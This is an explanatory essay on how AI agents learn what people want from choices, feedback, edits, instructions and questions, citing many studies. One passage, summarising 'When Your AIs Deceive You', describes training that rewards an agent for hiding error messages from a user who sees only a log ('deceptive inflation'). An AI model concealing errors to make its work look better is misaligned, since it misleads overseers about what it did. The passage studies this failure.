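Hong and colleagues proved a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result applies when actions vary continuously, like the force on a steering wheel. For any assumed model of human behaviour and any set of observations, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, yet the agent infers a badly wrong reward function for her. The construction changes her behaviour at exactly the actions the agent observed, and such a match is unlikely to occur by chance.

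The optimistic result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/*c* times the average gap between the person's behaviour and the model, where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. This limit falls steadily as the model improves.

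Hong and colleagues checked this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted their assumed model from near-perfect play toward an imitation of the players, their estimate of the pad's location improved, with no sudden failures. The result is encouraging, but it covers one bias in one game, where the researchers had to infer only a single number. They also assumed that the data determine a unique reward function, so the result doesn't address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

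Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that distance between parameters is a poor measure of error, because two reward functions can be numerically close but rank behaviours in opposite orders. They instead compare how the functions rank possible behaviours, and find that if the agent is even slightly wrong about how heavily a person discounts the future, the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one.

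Suppose checking into a hotel gave the traveller 99 units of reward and checking out a day later took away 100. If she discounted the future by 1 percent a day, the loss of 100 tomorrow would count as 99 today and cancel the gain. An agent that assumes this rate can attribute such a pair of rewards to her, at any scale, without changing its predictions. But if her true rate is 2 percent, the loss counts as 98, so the pair is worth 1 unit to her. Scaled up to 99,000 and 100,000, the pair is worth 1,000, which could outweigh everything else she cares about.

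No sensible agent would attribute that to a traveller, and an agent that considers only fares and hours cannot. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may remove such cases, provided the true function stays among them. Their disagreement with Hong and colleagues is therefore largely about how much an agent can safely rule out in advance. An agent booking flights can rule out a great deal, but a short list of possible motives is more likely to omit the real one when the agent has access to someone's whole life.

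Restricting the possibilities can make it harmful to misjudge the sensitivity *β*. In Skalse and Abate's earlier analysis, this error is harmless because the formula contains only the product of *β* and the values, so the agent can offset a wrong *β* by rescaling every reward. The flight agent can't do this, because it counts a dollar of fare as a dollar of cost. Suppose the traveller's *w* is $40 and she picks B over A 86 percent of the time. An agent that assumes half her true sensitivity will infer a *w* of $55 and overpay for speed.

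### When impulse and reflection disagree

Some choices mislead because the person wishes she had chosen differently. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

In their model a user views a stream of items, such as videos. If an item appeals to her impulsive self, which happens with probability *p*, she moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item the reflective self remains interested with probability *q*. While interested it gains an average value *v* per item, and every item costs it *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she visits at all, the expected number of items she views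 is

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and her expected net benefit, as her reflective self judges it, is

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first term in each formula covers the time when she wants to be there, and the second covers the time when only impulse keeps her. With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the results are:

| Impulsive appeal, *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
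|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |

As *p* rises, she watches more and benefits less. Once *p* exceeds 10/11, a visit would leave her worse off than staying away, so she stops coming. A platform that tracked only viewing time would see steady improvement until she quit. But sessions can also get longer because the content is better. If *p* is zero and better content raises *q* to 0.95, she again views 20 items, but her net benefit is 20. The platform can't tell the two cases apart from session length alone.

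The platform in this model aims to make its users happy, so the harm comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from greed. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a browser plugin working only for the user would make the same mistake if it saw only her engagement. So would a personal agent that learned her tastes from her clicks. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to visit in the first place, which suggests that this decision is better evidence of what she wants. For example, cancelling a subscription the next morning may reveal more about her preferences than watching a twentieth video the night before.

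Treating the preferences people have on reflection as their real ones is a normative assumption. It fits the definition of a preference as an all-things-considered ranking. But an agent still has to work out which choices people made on reflection, and people sometimes plan evenings that seem virtuous but that they don't want.

A user who understands how the system learns can try to correct it through her behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses a listener who wants calm music while she works, on a service that gains from long sessions. Her reflective self decides whether to start a track, and her impulsive self determines how long she listens. Suppose lively music keeps her listening for 20 tracks and calm music for 5. Even if she always accepts calm music, she has to refuse lively music more than three times in four before calm music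 becomes the better choice for the service. Her task is harder still if other listeners who do want lively music have shaped what the service plays by default.

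## Learning from feedback and corrections

The listener in that model could influence the music service only through what she played. Most agents also let people react to the agent's actions. These reactions are usually easier to interpret than choices made elsewhere, because the agent has a record of what it just did, but each kind of reaction still leaves some uncertainty about what the person wants.

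| Feedback | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The traveller sees two flights and picks B | How she ranks anything else |
| Rating | She gives a booking three stars | Which part she disliked |
| Approval | She taps "confirm" | Whether she would have liked another flight more |
| Edit | She rewrites the agent's email to a hotel | Why she changed it, and whether she fixed everything |
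| Interruption | She stops the agent at the checkout | Whether it made a mistake or she changed her mind |
| Silence | She does nothing | Whether she is satisfied, or even looked |

People interrupt agents for especially varied reasons. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants stepped in because the agent's actions didn't match their preferences, but also to correct errors, get past captchas and awkward menus, and prevent mistakes they couldn't undo. Users may also interrupt to change the task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests agents on users who add to, revise or withdraw a request midway. In these cases, the agent may have understood the original request perfectly.

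### Comparisons and reward models

Comparisons have the best-developed theory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used them to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs tasks without giving them a reward function. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict their choices, while the robot or program learned by trial and error to earn the reward the model predicted.

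If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the total rewards the model gives to the two clips, then

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, is the noisily rational formula for two options. The chance that a person prefers one option to the other depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a 50 percent chance, while an option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 percent chance, and one higher by 2 has an 88 percent chance. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

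Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the clip the person chose. If the network gave clip 1 an 88 percent chance and the person picks it, the penalty is about 0.13. If the person picks clip 2, the penalty is about 2.1, and training raises clip 2's reward and lowers clip 1's. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time.

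In one set of experiments, about an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which a person can recognise but can't easily demonstrate. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1 percent of what the programs did. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and companies later used it to train chatbots, including ChatGPT.

A reward model normally combines the judgements of many people, so it doesn't describe any particular one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A shared reward model gives both styles about the same reward and satisfies neither user. More data from the same mixture of people would only make the average more precise.

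*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that general reward models did poorly at judging individual users' preferences, and that larger models were not reliably better. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), even reward models trained on ratings of personalised answers produced scores that had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so part of the problem is that outsiders are poor judges of what suits someone else.

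### One person's edits

One person is unlikely to compare hundreds of clips to teach an agent her preferences. Only 1 to 3 percent of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to figures cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), and frequent requests for feedback can make users less satisfied. Edits to an agent's work avoid this problem because people make them for their own purposes.

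Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set out a framework for learning from edits, PRELUDE, and an algorithm, CIPHER. Suppose a user gives CIPHER some notes and asks for an email. It works as follows:

1. The agent writes a draft, and the user edits it before sending it.
2. If she changed more than a set amount, a language model describes in words a preference that would explain her changes, such as "informal, short, no closing".
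3. The agent stores the description with a numerical summary of the context.
4. For the next email, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past contexts, merges them and adds the result to its prompt.

The language model itself never changes, and the user can read and correct what the agent has inferred about her.

GPT-4 played the user in the main tests, with a different hidden preference for each type of document. Over 200 rounds, CIPHER reduced editing by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails. An agent that knew the true preferences would have reduced it by 86 and 94 percent. Two simpler methods that ignored context and inferred a single preference for all documents increased the editing of summaries by 20 and 35 percent, compared with learning nothing. Three people also edited some of the summaries, but they followed preferences the researchers had assigned,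 so the test is weak evidence of how people edit for their own reasons.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an agent can learn from a user's edits. It can imitate the edited text, treat the edit as a comparison in which the user preferred the new version, or learn to reduce the amount of editing its drafts need. Imitation works badly if the user fixed only the worst sentence and sent an email she still disliked. The comparison is still valid in that case, since she did prefer the new version. Misra and colleagues prove that the best method depends on the user and the data, so they train a model with each method and gradually favour the one whose drafts the user edits least.

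Storing a preference doesn't ensure that the agent will use it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems on preferences about how an agent should assist someone. Systems that retrieved notes by similarity, as CIPHER does, did no better than no memory at all, partly because they failed to find stored preferences when needed. An agent that kept its notes in files did better, but applied preferences in contexts where they didn't belong.

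### Corrections to actions

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, extended this approach to agents that act. Their agent checks its memory, asks a question if the request is ambiguous, acts, and rewrites its notes if the user corrects it. Simulated users, some with deliberately unusual tastes, asked it to fetch and place household objects or to choose among three products, with the option of buying none. After a learning period, the researchers stopped all feedback and tested the agent on new requests. These are the percentages it got right:

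| What the agent had learned from | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no memory) | 32.3 | 27.8 |
| Answers to its questions | 54.1 | 34.4 |
| Corrections after mistakes | 67.9 | 38.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 41.3 |

Corrections alone produced most of the gain, but an agent that learns only from corrections has to make mistakes first, and some purchases are nonrefundable. Even the best shopping agent failed more than half the time, because one unacceptable feature made a product wrong. The simulated shoppers made learning easier by naming the feature they objected to. Real corrections may be vaguer, and *LiveAsset* (2026) points out that a correction can show that something is wrong without showing what the person wanted instead.

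There is less evidence from real users. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a robot learned from the typed corrections of five novices, although the researchers had told them which preference to teach. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined how people react in ordinary chatbot conversations. Training models on what those people said helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

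Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful but that automated evaluation often misses its value. They had models revise answers from real conversations with and without the user's complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 percent for a large model and from 26 to 53 percent for a small one. Yet when only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, a separate judge model preferred that revision in 34 percent of cases for the large model and 54 percent for the small one. The fix rates are uncertain because they also came from an automated judge, which agreed only weakly with human checkers on the real conversations.

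Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed complaints that reflected personal taste, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and then adding that it should be vegan. Their filter put about half of the complaints in this category. A company training a model for everyone has good reason to discard these, but a personal agent should keep them.

### Feedback as a choice among options

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a single method for interpreting all these reactions. The agent treats each reaction as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them. This requires specifying what else the person could have done and what behaviour each option would have led to. The agent can then apply the noisily rational formula to the rewards of those behaviours.

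Suppose the traveller presses "stop" as the agent is about to buy flight A. If she had done nothing, the agent would have bought the ticket, so her choice is evidence that she prefers having no ticket yet to having flight A. It isn't evidence that she wants flight B. A thumbs-down instead reflects how the agent did relative to her expectations. Studies cited by Jeon and colleagues found that people reward and punish robots on this basis, so she may give a thumbs-down to a good itinerary because she expected a better one.

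If a person's feedback signals are independent given her preferences, the agent can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, as in Bayes' rule. It can also learn from which kind of feedback she chose. For example, pressing "stop" when she could have typed a correction suggests a more serious problem.

As with purchases, the agent can be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. If someone takes over to solve a captcha, an agent that assumes she was deciding whether to buy the product will infer that she disliked it.

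### What silence means

Silence is also a choice, but complaining takes effort, so people may say nothing about things they dislike. Suppose half of users dislike an action, 30 percent of those complain, and satisfied users never do. After one silence,

P(dislike | silence) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41.

Suppose an agent thinks a user is equally likely to like or dislike its work, and the user doesn't complain. If about 30 percent of dissatisfied users complain and satisfied users never do, the user's silence lowers the probability of dislike only from 0.50 to 0.41. An agent that wrongly assumes 90 percent of dissatisfied users complain would lower it to 0.09 and treat the user's approval as nearly certain.

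Repeated silence tells an agent more than a single silence only if each one is new evidence. Suppose the agent starts with a 0.5 probability that the user is dissatisfied. If a dissatisfied user has an independent 30 percent chance of complaining each time, seven silences bring that probability below 0.09. But if 30 percent of people always complain when dissatisfied and the rest never do, the first silence rules out a dissatisfied user who complains, which lowers the probability to 0.41, and later silences don't change it.

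CIPHER treats a draft that the user barely changed as confirmation that it used the right preference. Liang and colleagues' agent leaves its memory unchanged when the user gives no feedback. If few people complain, doing so is safer because it ignores little evidence.

An agent that is too optimistic about whether it succeeded can badly damage its own performance. In an experiment from *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small language model learned from simulated users who sometimes gave up but thanked it politely. Two of five runs reached test scores of 55 and 57 after 14 days, close to the 62 of a version with a perfect judge of success. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. In each of those three, the model had mistaken one to three polite exits for success on the first night, and almost everything it learned afterward came from failed attempts.

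Silence can also mean approval. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes trainers who gradually stop praising good behaviour once the learner has adopted it. An agent that took the missing praise as criticism would unlearn what it had got right. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) reports that some trainers mainly reward, some mainly punish and some hardly respond. An agent therefore needs to estimate how often the person it acts for complains, for example by occasionally asking about actions that drew no response.

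### Approval from someone who saw only part of the work

Explicit approval can mislead too, because much of an agent's work happens out of sight. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when people compare an agent's attempts at a task but see only part of each. In their model, the person forms a belief about what happened and prefers the attempt that is better on average under that belief. Standard training assumes the person saw everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns how good the work looks to that person and favours the agent whose work looks best.

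Lang and colleagues proved that if the same events always look the same to the person, and the ideal behaviour isn't the one that looks best to her, the trained agent will have at least one of two faults compared with an ideal agent. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent looks better than the ideal one and causes the person to overestimate its work more. In *overjustification*, the agent corrects her underestimates but does worse work as a result. An agent can have either fault without intending to deceive.

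In one example, an agent installs software while the user sees only a log. If she assumes that an empty log means nothing went wrong, training can reward the agent for hiding error messages. If she is too suspicious of an empty log, training can reward the agent for filling the log with details she doesn't want.

One remedy is to include the person's beliefs in the model. In four small tests, this led to the best behaviour three times, while standard training never did. But the researchers knew the simulated person's beliefs exactly, and even exact knowledge isn't always enough. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent hid errors, the agent can't learn from any number of comparisons how much the person minds the hiding. When there is no such ambiguity, small mistakes about the person's beliefs cause only small mistakes about what they value.

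Lang and colleagues suggested modelling people's beliefs about the few features that matter to them, since nobody forms beliefs about every detail. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea. People can also wrongly predict how an agent's help will turn out, so *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting their feedback with the benefit of hindsight. A traveller who rates her ticket after the trip, for example, knows what the layover was like.

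## Learning from what a person says

A traveller can tell the agent what they want before it buys anything, whereas a rating given after the trip comes too late to improve that trip. What they say can also include facts that no purchase history contains. They could even state *w* outright by saying, "I'd pay up to $40 to save an hour." But few people talk about their time that way, so the agent has to infer a good deal from what they say instead.

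### What an instruction leaves open

A traveller who tells an agent to "buy the cheapest flight to Washington" has given it a goal. She hasn't told it about trade-offs, such as how much more she would pay to avoid a night in an airport, or exceptions, such as a flight that lands after her meeting has started. She also hasn't said which means the agent may use. It might join an airline's loyalty scheme in her name to get a members' fare, and she may or may not mind.

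People leave some details out of their instructions deliberately. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that a user may be unable to specify every step of a task in advance, and that an agent is useful because it can work out the means from a goal and some constraints. A taxi passenger, for example, gives an address and leaves the turns to the driver. Writing an instruction that settled everything would take as long as doing the errand. Incomplete instructions are also a familiar legal problem with human agents. Riedl and Desai, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, note that law and computer science both recognise the problem and have ways of holding an agent to what the principal wants and no more.

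An agent still has to act in some way on matters its instructions leave out. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared bargaining agents whose prompts (their written instructions) stated a penalty for delay with agents whose prompts didn't mention one. The agents without a stated penalty took longer. When the buyer made the first offer, they averaged 4.1 rounds instead of 3.4, and about 97 or 98 percent of negotiations ended in agreement either way. The extra rounds did no harm because delay carried no penalty in that version. But an agent might take just as long for a buyer who needed the goods by Friday and forgot to mention it.

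A person gives an agent different kinds of evidence about her preferences when she instructs it, describes herself ("I'm not fussy about airlines"), sets a standing rule ("never book a connection under an hour") or answers a question.

An instruction concerns one task, and the agent has to infer the preference behind it. Suppose 80 percent of travellers with a *w* of $10 would ask for "the cheapest flight", as would 40 percent of those with a *w* of $40 and 10 percent of those with a *w* of $100. If the agent starts with equal probabilities for the three values and then hears this request, Bayes' rule gives new probabilities of about 62, 31 and 8 percent. The average *w* is then $26, and flight B, the faster and more expensive one, is still ahead by about $14. With these made-up numbers, the word "cheapest" is weaker evidence than the coach receipt was. But it is also a request, and the traveller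 can reasonably expect the agent to honour it whatever it has inferred about her.

A self-description covers many tasks but is usually vague, and people may describe the person they would like to be. A standing rule is more precise, but it can produce absurd results in a case its author didn't foresee. For example, a rule against short connections could exclude the only route to a funeral because it has a 55-minute connection. An answer to a question fits the case at hand best, because the agent can ask about the specific flights it has found, but the agent has to know what to ask.

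### Prompts against past choices

Ellis and Huang tested how well people's words convey their preferences, compared with a record of their choices. They recruited adults in the United States online between February and April 2026 and analysed data from 267 of them. Each person first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries, such as a certain payment and a chance of a larger one. Lotteries suit this test because people differ in how much risk they will accept for a higher payment, and researchers can set the odds and prizes exactly.

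Participants then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. Their 13 choices stayed on the screen while they wrote, and they had to spend at least a minute on it. Finally, they made 13 new choices, similar to the first set. They didn't know that the researchers would compare these with an agent's predictions, so they had no reason to choose in line with what they had written. The agent's predictions could determine their bonus, which gave them a reason to write a good prompt.

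Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, predicted the new choices from different information about each person:

| What the agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices from easy questions | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |

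The agent with no information did fairly well because many people choose alike. A prompt added six percentage points over that baseline, and earlier choices added nine. The difference between the two is statistically clear but small, less than half a question in 13, and it appeared in both easy and hard questions. Two earlier choices matched the prompt if they came from questions on which people disagree. Choices on easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better, were less informative.

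Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. Claude wrote its prompts from the same 13 choices and instructions as the participants, and its prompts predicted about as well as the choices themselves, so the information can be put into words. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants', and used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often. The participants used "highest" and "chance" more often.

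OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 74 percent with prompts Claude had written and 71 percent with prompts it had written itself. A different model could therefore use Claude's prompts, and the quality of the writing mattered. This makes it less likely that Claude simply writes in a way that suits Claude. Ellis and Huang also report that the gap between the two agents was smaller for people whose prompts resembled Claude's, but this is weak evidence because the resemblance explains only about 1 percent of the variation in the gap.

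The prompts did worst for people whose choices broke a standard rule of economics. Under expected utility theory, a person values a lottery by multiplying the utility *u* of each prize by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose she prefers a certain prize *M* to an 80 percent chance of a larger prize *H*, and winning nothing has a utility of zero. Then

*u*(*M*) > 0.8 *u*(*H*), and dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 *u*(*M*) > 0.2 *u*(*H*).

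She should therefore also prefer a 25 percent chance of *M* to a 20 percent chance of *H*. Many people switch to *H* in the second case, a pattern related to one that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. The first 13 questions gave each participant four opportunities to reverse their preference in this way or in the opposite direction, and three-quarters of participants did so at least once. Each reversal lowered the prompt-based agent's accuracy by about 4.1 points and the choice-based agent's by 2.6. Among people with no reversals, the two agents' accuracy did not differ significantly.

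Ellis and Huang suggest that this may be because people who don't obey the theory have more to describe. Someone who obeys it only has to convey how much she values money, while the others must also convey how they treat certainty and small probabilities. They may never have noticed this about themselves, but their choices still reflect it.

The choice-based agent did better for 46 percent of participants, the prompt-based agent did better for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. Participants were poor judges of which agent to use. Leaving out the ties, 56 percent picked the agent that was better for them, which is not significantly more than chance. Most chose the agent they believed was at least as good, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong beliefs about how well the agents did. Those who chose the prompt-based agent thought it did better than the choice-based one, but on average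 it did worse.

A designer who gives an agent both a prompt and the person's choices still has to consider how the agent will weigh them. When the prompt and the choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Ellis and Huang suspect that the companies' training methods explain the difference. Two agents with the same information about a person could therefore give her words quite different weight.

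### What the comparison can't settle

The second set of lotteries closely resembled the first, which favours an agent that learns from past choices. A lottery has a few prizes and probabilities, all visible on one screen, while a trip also involves other people, dates and places, and a traveller may have made no similar choices before. An agent could use a statement such as "I don't take risks with the rent money" in situations that neither set contained.

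The experiment also treats what people chose as the truth about what they wanted. If a participant writes "always take the higher average payment" but then loses her nerve and picks a safer option with a lower average, the comparison counts her prompt as wrong, even if she would stand by it on reflection. Such cases may be common. In Empiricrafting's podcast interview *Alex Imas*, the behavioural economist describes an ongoing study that measures people's preferences and then asks them to program an agent to face the same choices. He reports that they give the agent the preferences they aspire to rather than the ones they display. *AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates the long-term preferences people express from immediate desires they often regret.

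A prompt can be a good instruction for an agent even if it poorly predicts what the person will do. If a traveller says she wants to stop taking overnight coaches, her many receipts for them don't prove otherwise, but they do mean the agent has to guess whether she means it when the coach is $90 cheaper.

### Instructing an agent to bargain

An agent may predict poorly from a prompt because the person has unusual tastes or because the prompt is badly written. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) removed differences in taste by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote a "strategic playbook" for an agent that would negotiate the price of a used 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade it in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between left both better off and split $4,000 between them. If they failed to agree, neither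 gained anything.

Each participant wrote one playbook as buyer and one as seller. Their bonus rose with the share of the $4,000 that their two agents won. Participants saw examples of good and bad prompts and could run simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their playbooks. The agents then bargained with other participants' agents over several rounds. In a comparison group, people negotiated the same sale with each other directly.

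The agents' results varied at least as much as those of the human negotiators. Randomness in the language model's output doesn't fully explain this variation, because some people's agents consistently did better than others' against different opponents. A numerical representation of the prompts' text accounted for about 63 percent of the variation in results, while the participants' measured characteristics accounted for about 17 percent. Using a better model made little difference.

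Part of the explanation is that human negotiators often split the difference, which keeps their results close together. Imas told Empiricrafting that the agents did this only when their prompts included that instruction, as a few did. People can easily leave a convention out of a playbook when everyone follows it without thinking.

*Agentic Interactions* introduces the term *machine fluency* for the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues one's own objective. People's characteristics partly predict this ability, so agents could become a new source of inequality, with two buyers who have the same budget and software paying different prices. In the experiment, some effects of gender and personality were the reverse of those in negotiations directly between people.

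*Specification hazard* is the risk that a principal's instructions fail to convey what the principal wants. A seller who writes "be friendly and make sure we close the deal" may get a friendly agent that closes at $18,100, because she took it for granted that the agent would also want a high price. She could offer a human agent a commission as motivation in situations her instructions didn't cover. Imas and colleagues argue that with an AI agent, whose objectives she can't inspect, results will depend less on incentives and more on whether the agent has understood her.

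There is other evidence that wording matters, though it doesn't show which wording to use. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which agents bargained with each other using prompts written by the entrants. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt for warmth from 0 to 100, and agents with warmer prompts got significantly better results. But people who write warm prompts may also write more careful ones, so adding kind words to a prompt with a bad strategy might not help.

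Fluency looks somewhat different in ordinary conversation with AI, where skilled users push back on a model's output and refine it, and less skilled users rarely do, according to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026). That skill helps least when an agent works alone. The car negotiators could rehearse beforehand, but nobody could correct their agents' tone once the real bargaining began.

It is unclear how far the result extends to real markets. One of the interviewers, Andrey Fradkin, objected that a personal agent will probably pass the bargaining to a specialist agent, which would make the details of a customer's wording matter less. Imas agreed, and described the experiment as proof that such an effect can exist. A specialist could make up for poor tactics, but someone would still have to tell it what the customer wanted. The participants had an advantage over ordinary customers here, because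 the researchers had told them exactly what to want.

### Asking questions

If people can't write a complete instruction, the agent can ask about what is missing. Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues proposed a way for language models to do this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). In their method, *generative active task elicitation*, the model interviews the user before doing the task. It can ask open-ended questions or invent borderline cases for the user to judge. They tried it on recommending articles, checking whether email addresses were valid and making moral judgements. The answers were often more informative than prompts the users wrote or examples they labelled, and users said the interview took less effort.

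An interview helps because it is easier to recognise an exception than to think of one. It never occurred to the traveller to rule out a 20-hour layover, but she would answer immediately if asked about one. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment in which agents traded people's belongings, each participant's intake interview became the prompt for their agent.

A question helps the agent choose a flight only if the answer could change its choice. If it asks "What matters to you in a flight?", she will probably reply "price and comfort", which fits every value of *w*. If it asks "Would you pay $300 more to arrive twelve hours sooner?", it learns whether she values an hour at more or less than $25, and so which flight to buy. Finding out whether she values an hour at $40 or at $100 would teach the agent a lot about her, but it wouldn't affect the choice, because she should take flight B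 in either case.

Agents have been slow to learn this skill. *UserBench* (Cheng Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests them with simulated users who are planning trips, begin with a vague request and reveal their preferences bit by bit. Even the best models of that time uncovered fewer than 30 percent of the preferences by asking. In 2026 tests by Yin and colleagues, newer models still struggled to decide whether to use past conversations to fill a gap or ask the user about it.

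Asking is also limited because an agent can ask only about gaps it has noticed in its knowledge of the person's preferences, whereas a correction can reveal a gap it has missed. This may help explain why Liang and colleagues' agent learned more from corrections than from answers to its questions.

### Questions that shape their answers

The simulated users in these tests have a fixed list of preferences and report it when the agent asks. Real people may have no such list. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet nearly always paid a small prize, and the other paid a large prize less often. Many people chose the safer bet, but many of them put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price each.

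No single ranking of the two bets explains both answers. Only the question changed here, whereas the choices that violate expected utility theory involve different lotteries. A common explanation is that people focus more on the sums of money when naming a price and more on the odds of winning when choosing. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people often form a preference when asked for it, partly from what the question brings to mind, instead of recalling one they already had. Psychologists call the result a *constructed preference*.

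The traveller could do the same with her flights. Suppose the agent asks how much more she would pay to arrive twelve hours sooner. She thinks about money and says $200, which puts *w* at about $17 and makes flight A the better choice. If the agent instead shows her both itineraries and asks which she would take, she notices the 38 hours and picks B, which puts *w* above $25. An agent that asked only one of these questions would get a clear answer and couldn't tell that the other question would have contradicted it.

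This is a deeper problem than noise. Bayes' rule treats an answer as evidence of a preference that already existed, which repeated noisy answers would gradually reveal. If the question helped to create the preference, asking it again would only make the agent more confident in a preference it had helped to produce. Asking the question in two different forms is a better check. If both answers point to the same flight, the wording probably doesn't matter for this purchase. If they point to different flights, the agent has found a trade-off that she hasn't settled, and it can show her the conflict instead of averaging the two numbers.

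Some preferences are more stable. Someone with a nut allergy will refuse the satay however the waiter phrases the offer. Construction matters most for trade-offs between things people don't usually compare, such as money and time spent in an airport, and those are the preferences an agent most often has to fill in because the person hasn't stated them.

*Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, extends the point from single questions to long relationships. It argues that most work on aligning AI with human preferences mistakenly treats those preferences as fixed targets, although systems that adapt to a person also influence what she pays attention to and comes to value. The paper recommends that designers attend to how preferences develop over time. To do that, designers need some view of which changes are good, and they can't get it from a person's preferences alone if the system has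 already influenced them.

Users in the 2023 interviews said that the model's questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This fits both views of what questions do. If preferences exist before anyone asks about them, the questions uncovered what those users already wanted. If people construct preferences as they answer, the model helped determine what the users wanted by raising some considerations and not others. A traveller's sincere "yes, that's what I meant" would also fit both views.

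## Preferences and circumstances the agent never sees

Asking a question in two forms can reveal a trade-off that the traveller hasn't settled, but the agent first has to know there is something to ask about. A *private preference* is a preference, or a circumstance that determines one, that doesn't show up in any of the signals the agent receives.

Some preferences have never come up. The traveller may hate small propeller planes, but if none of her trips has involved one, she has never had a reason to refuse one or complain. Asking her directly would reveal this.

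An agent may miss a decisive circumstance because it isn't in the records the agent can read. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight, and her employer won't pay for a fare above $1,200. The policy is on a company system that the agent can't open. She would mention the limit if she realised the agent didn't know about it.

People leave other constraints unsaid because they seem too obvious to mention. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers give only as much information as their listener needs. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test set of 400 requests for advice based on United Nations and human rights reports, applies this idea to people in hardship. A refugee without papers may ask how to treat a burn and not mention her legal status, because she lives with its restrictions every day. Her request can still contain a clue, since someone who asks for an elaborate way around a simple problem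 may be unable to use the usual solution.

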